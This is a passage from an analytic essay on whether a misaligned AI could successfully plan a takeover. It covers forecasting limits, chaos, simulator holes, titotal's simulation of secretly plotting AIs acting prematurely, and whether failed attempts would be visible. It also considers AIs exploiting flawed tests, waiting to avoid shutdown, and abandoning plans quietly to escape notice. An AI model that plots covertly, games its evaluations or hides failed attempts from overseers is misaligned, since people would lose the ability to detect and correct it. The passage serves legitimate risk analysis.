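In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace also notes that people learn from society by copying habits and by using things like factories, whose design contains knowledge that even the owner could not explain. But Grace's best guess is that AI systems will extract more from humanity's accumulated knowledge than people do.

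The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group treats social knowledge as a skill like any other. Because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, it attributes the decades that self-driving cars needed to current AI's inefficient learning from data, which it says could improve. It also notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful from them.

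The driving example offers limited support, because a teenager has already spent 16 years among people and traffic. The conversations are a better argument, since Suh and colleagues' best simulated users had learned from real messages. However, such messages mainly show how people talk to a chatbot and contain little about how a council divides when somebody sues it. Reed answers that efficient learning does not help where the relevant data do not exist.

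How much this matters depends on what the planner needs to know. Other cities have records of how drivers respond to road charges, and a good learner could extract more from them, but there may be almost no record of how a particular judge views such charges.

Reed's forecast also concerns an AI that improves inside a data centre, largely cut off from the economy. Reed expects AI to gain the missing experience once companies use it widely. Reed's argument is therefore about when and how an AI could become a good social planner, and gives no reason to think it never could.

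### How far better prediction goes

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some errors are unavoidable because events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project accepts that a limit exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level. Its main evidence is that human forecasting has improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually accurate forecasters and found better ways to combine their estimates. It concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve.

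*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, published by the research group AI Impacts, bases a similar argument on chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow rapidly. In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. At that rate, measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by only about four collisions, since 5⁴ is 625.

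*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that this argument would also rule out successful human planning. AI Impacts itself notes that the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact path is not. A randomized simulator needs only those statistics. Pinball players don't need to forecast the ball's whole path either, because they can redirect it with the flippers.

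Better prediction may still help less than people expect when a plan has many steps. Grace describes a possible world in which only slightly more complicated schemes are feasible before uncertainty overwhelms them. If each step depends on somebody reacting as expected, with a probability of 90 percent, and the plan cannot recover from a surprise, a ten-step plan succeeds 35 percent of the time. A better planner that halves the error rate to 5 percent can manage 20 steps with about the same chance of success, but a 100-step plan would still almost certainly fail.

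### Rehearsing over more possibilities

A planner cannot randomize over something it has not thought of, but a well-read AI would probably think of courts, elections and hostile neighbours. It could also turn some tacit knowledge into parameters. For example, if it does not know whether the director or the deputy really makes an office's decisions, it can simulate both cases.

Listing more possibilities makes planning harder, because the plan must then work in all of them or the planner must find out which is real. Yudkowsky and Soares propose building for ten best guesses at once, which assumes that the truth is among them and that one design can serve them all. They mention the first GPS satellites, whose builders programmed one clock using Einstein's theory and another without it. That case was easy because there were two known theories and room for both clocks. Social policies can be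 impossible to combine in this way, since a city cannot both charge and not charge the same drivers on the same day.

There is little evidence so far that AI can find actors that planners have missed, since Pei and colleagues did not test this. An AI that tests its plans on simulated people may also inherit the faults those people share, such as being too cooperative.

Reed is particularly worried about AIs optimizing against imperfect tests. On one coding benchmark, human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. More capable planners search more plans, which increases simulation optimization bias, but the plans they choose are not necessarily worse.

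Suppose the true values of plans are normally distributed with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and a simulator adds independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The table shows the average result when a planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

| Plans searched | Estimated value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 68 |
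| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 |

The larger search leads to more disappointment, but also to a better plan. This result depends on the errors being modest and independent. Suppose one plan in 10,000 exploits a hole in the simulator, such as a court it omits, and scores 1,000 points in simulation but is worthless in reality. A search of 100 plans has about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan, while a search of a million almost certainly includes one, and the planner will choose it. Reed's worry is justified when the simulator has a few large holes, as seems likely for a model of politics.

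A planner could instead choose plans that depend less on predicting people. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that when failures are expensive, it is often cheaper to build things that don't rely heavily on any one theory. The hypothetical city could do this by raising prices in its own car parks, though that would bring in less money than a successful charge. Whether such a plan exists depends on the goal.

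In the debate over AI takeover, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to gain much of its power through technology, especially biology. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of their book in the newsletter Understanding AI, replies that living things are also too complex to predict without slow experiments. The review finds their expectation at odds with their book's claim that nobody can predict what evolution or AI training will produce. If the review is right, relying on biology replaces one kind of uncertainty with another. People would also respond to a new technology once they noticed it.

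### Learning after the plan begins

An AI might not need to know much in advance if it could learn quickly once it started acting. Reed doubts that researchers, human or AI, could develop such a learning method in isolation, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare methods.

OpenAI's robot hand is a partial counterexample, since it learned in simulation how to adapt to a real cube. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, reports another reply, that an AI that becomes superhuman at programming may acquire general skills, such as organizing its own work, that let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Neither reply settles the matter for politics. The hand's real problems resembled its simulated ones, and it failed most often in its first moves, which in a social plan may be irreversible.

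Reed draws an analogy from playing Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed prepares alone for weeks, but the resulting expectations usually prove worthless within five minutes of play. Someone still wins every game, even though all the players face unpredictable opponents. In a conflict, a planner only has to adapt better than the other side, so poor forecasts alone do not mean defeat.

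For the same reason, an AI's advantage depends on who opposes it. The Understanding AI review argues that a rogue AI should be compared with people advised by the second-best AI, and that it would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. This assumes that the second-best AI is nearly as capable and is not itself misaligned.

### Whether failure would be visible

Even if an AI's early plans fail, people may not find out. The city's charge could fail publicly if a court cancelled it after the toll gates went up, or unnoticed if it didn't reduce traffic and nobody measured the traffic. The council could also drop the idea after one discouraging meeting with the transport agency, having spent almost nothing. Similarly, an AI's plan might fail in public, fail in a way that people mistake for an ordinary fault, or end after an unpromising first step.

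titotal's argument that faulty AIs will give humanity a warning needs public failures. To support it, titotal simulated 1,000 AIs that secretly plan a takeover. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs. The right answer is ten, and the estimates are spread around it with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident AI acts first, typically after about 3.8 years and so long before it is ready. In another version, better AIs arrive over five years. The median first attempt then comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years premature.

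Having many AIs helps only if they make different mistakes. titotal found that with just three AIs, the first attempt had a reasonable chance of coming on time. A larger group has the same problem if its members share errors, perhaps because developers built them from the same model. If 1,000 AIs all made the same estimate, they would give no more warning than one.

Another objection is that an AI could wait until it was almost certain of success. titotal replies that not every AI would be so cautious, and that waiting is risky because developers may shut the AI down or a more capable rival may appear. titotal acknowledges that the argument fails if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable very quickly.

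The simulation assumes that people notice every premature attempt. But a planner that is good at rehearsal will tend to favour plans it can abandon with little loss, as the city did when it started with one district. Unpredictable people may therefore lead careful planners to give up early, so that only reckless ones fail in public. If each failed attempt has a 10 percent chance of being public and recognizable as the work of an AI, three independent failures would include at least one such case 27 percent of the time, and 20 would do so 88 percent of the time.

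In *Will there be warning shots?*, also from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to stop it. This assumes it could handle human reactions well enough, which Reed and others dispute. But titotal's argument only requires a weaker AI to fail first, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may cause obvious disasters. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such failures. Developers keep retraining their models, so a model that expects its goals to change may act before it is ready. Models are also much better at some things than others, so they may misjudge what they can do.

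The larger disagreement is about what people would do next. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would draw the wrong lesson, such as that they need better AI for defence. They also doubt that developers could learn much from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes and redesign the spacecraft. But when an AI misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it.

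*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for a failure to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely, come early enough, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a workable policy response must be ready. To show what makes an impression, the post compares cyberattacks that predate capable AI agents. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated, but the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, is better remembered because it led to fuel shortages and panic buying.

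The absence of visible failures is also hard to interpret. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's position, and the charge of unfalsifiability has some force here. Suppose an observer initially considers it equally likely that no AI is plotting, that some are plotting carelessly, or that some are plotting carefully. If the chance of seeing no public failure is 100, 10 and 90 percent respectively, then after a quiet period the probabilities become 50, 5 and 45 percent. The lack of failures makes careless plotting much less likely, but it hardly helps to distinguish careful plotting from no plotting.

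### Developers and governments rehearse too

Developers and governments preparing for an AI emergency face the same difficulties. In exercises, they can vary the size of an incident or the delay before anyone detects it, but they cannot rehearse a kind of incident that nobody has imagined. They may also lack time for long deliberation or slow trial and error if AI progresses rapidly, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, warns.

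They do have some advantages over a secret planner. They can rehearse openly with the officials who would make the real decisions, and ask outsiders to find weaknesses. They can also choose measures that depend little on predicting what will go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making AI systems' actions reversible where possible, and using circuit breakers that automatically stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Regulators adopted new circuit breakers for financial markets after the sudden crash of 2010. A circuit breaker can stop a failure nobody foresaw, if the failure affects something the designers chose to monitor.

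*Preparing for a warning shot* recommends deciding on responses before an incident, when panic and self-interest have less influence. But people can also react to these plans. If a government announces that it will halt AI development after a certain kind of incident, companies have a reason to describe their incidents as something else. A rehearsal that treats companies' reports as accurate would miss this, no matter how many incidents it simulated.
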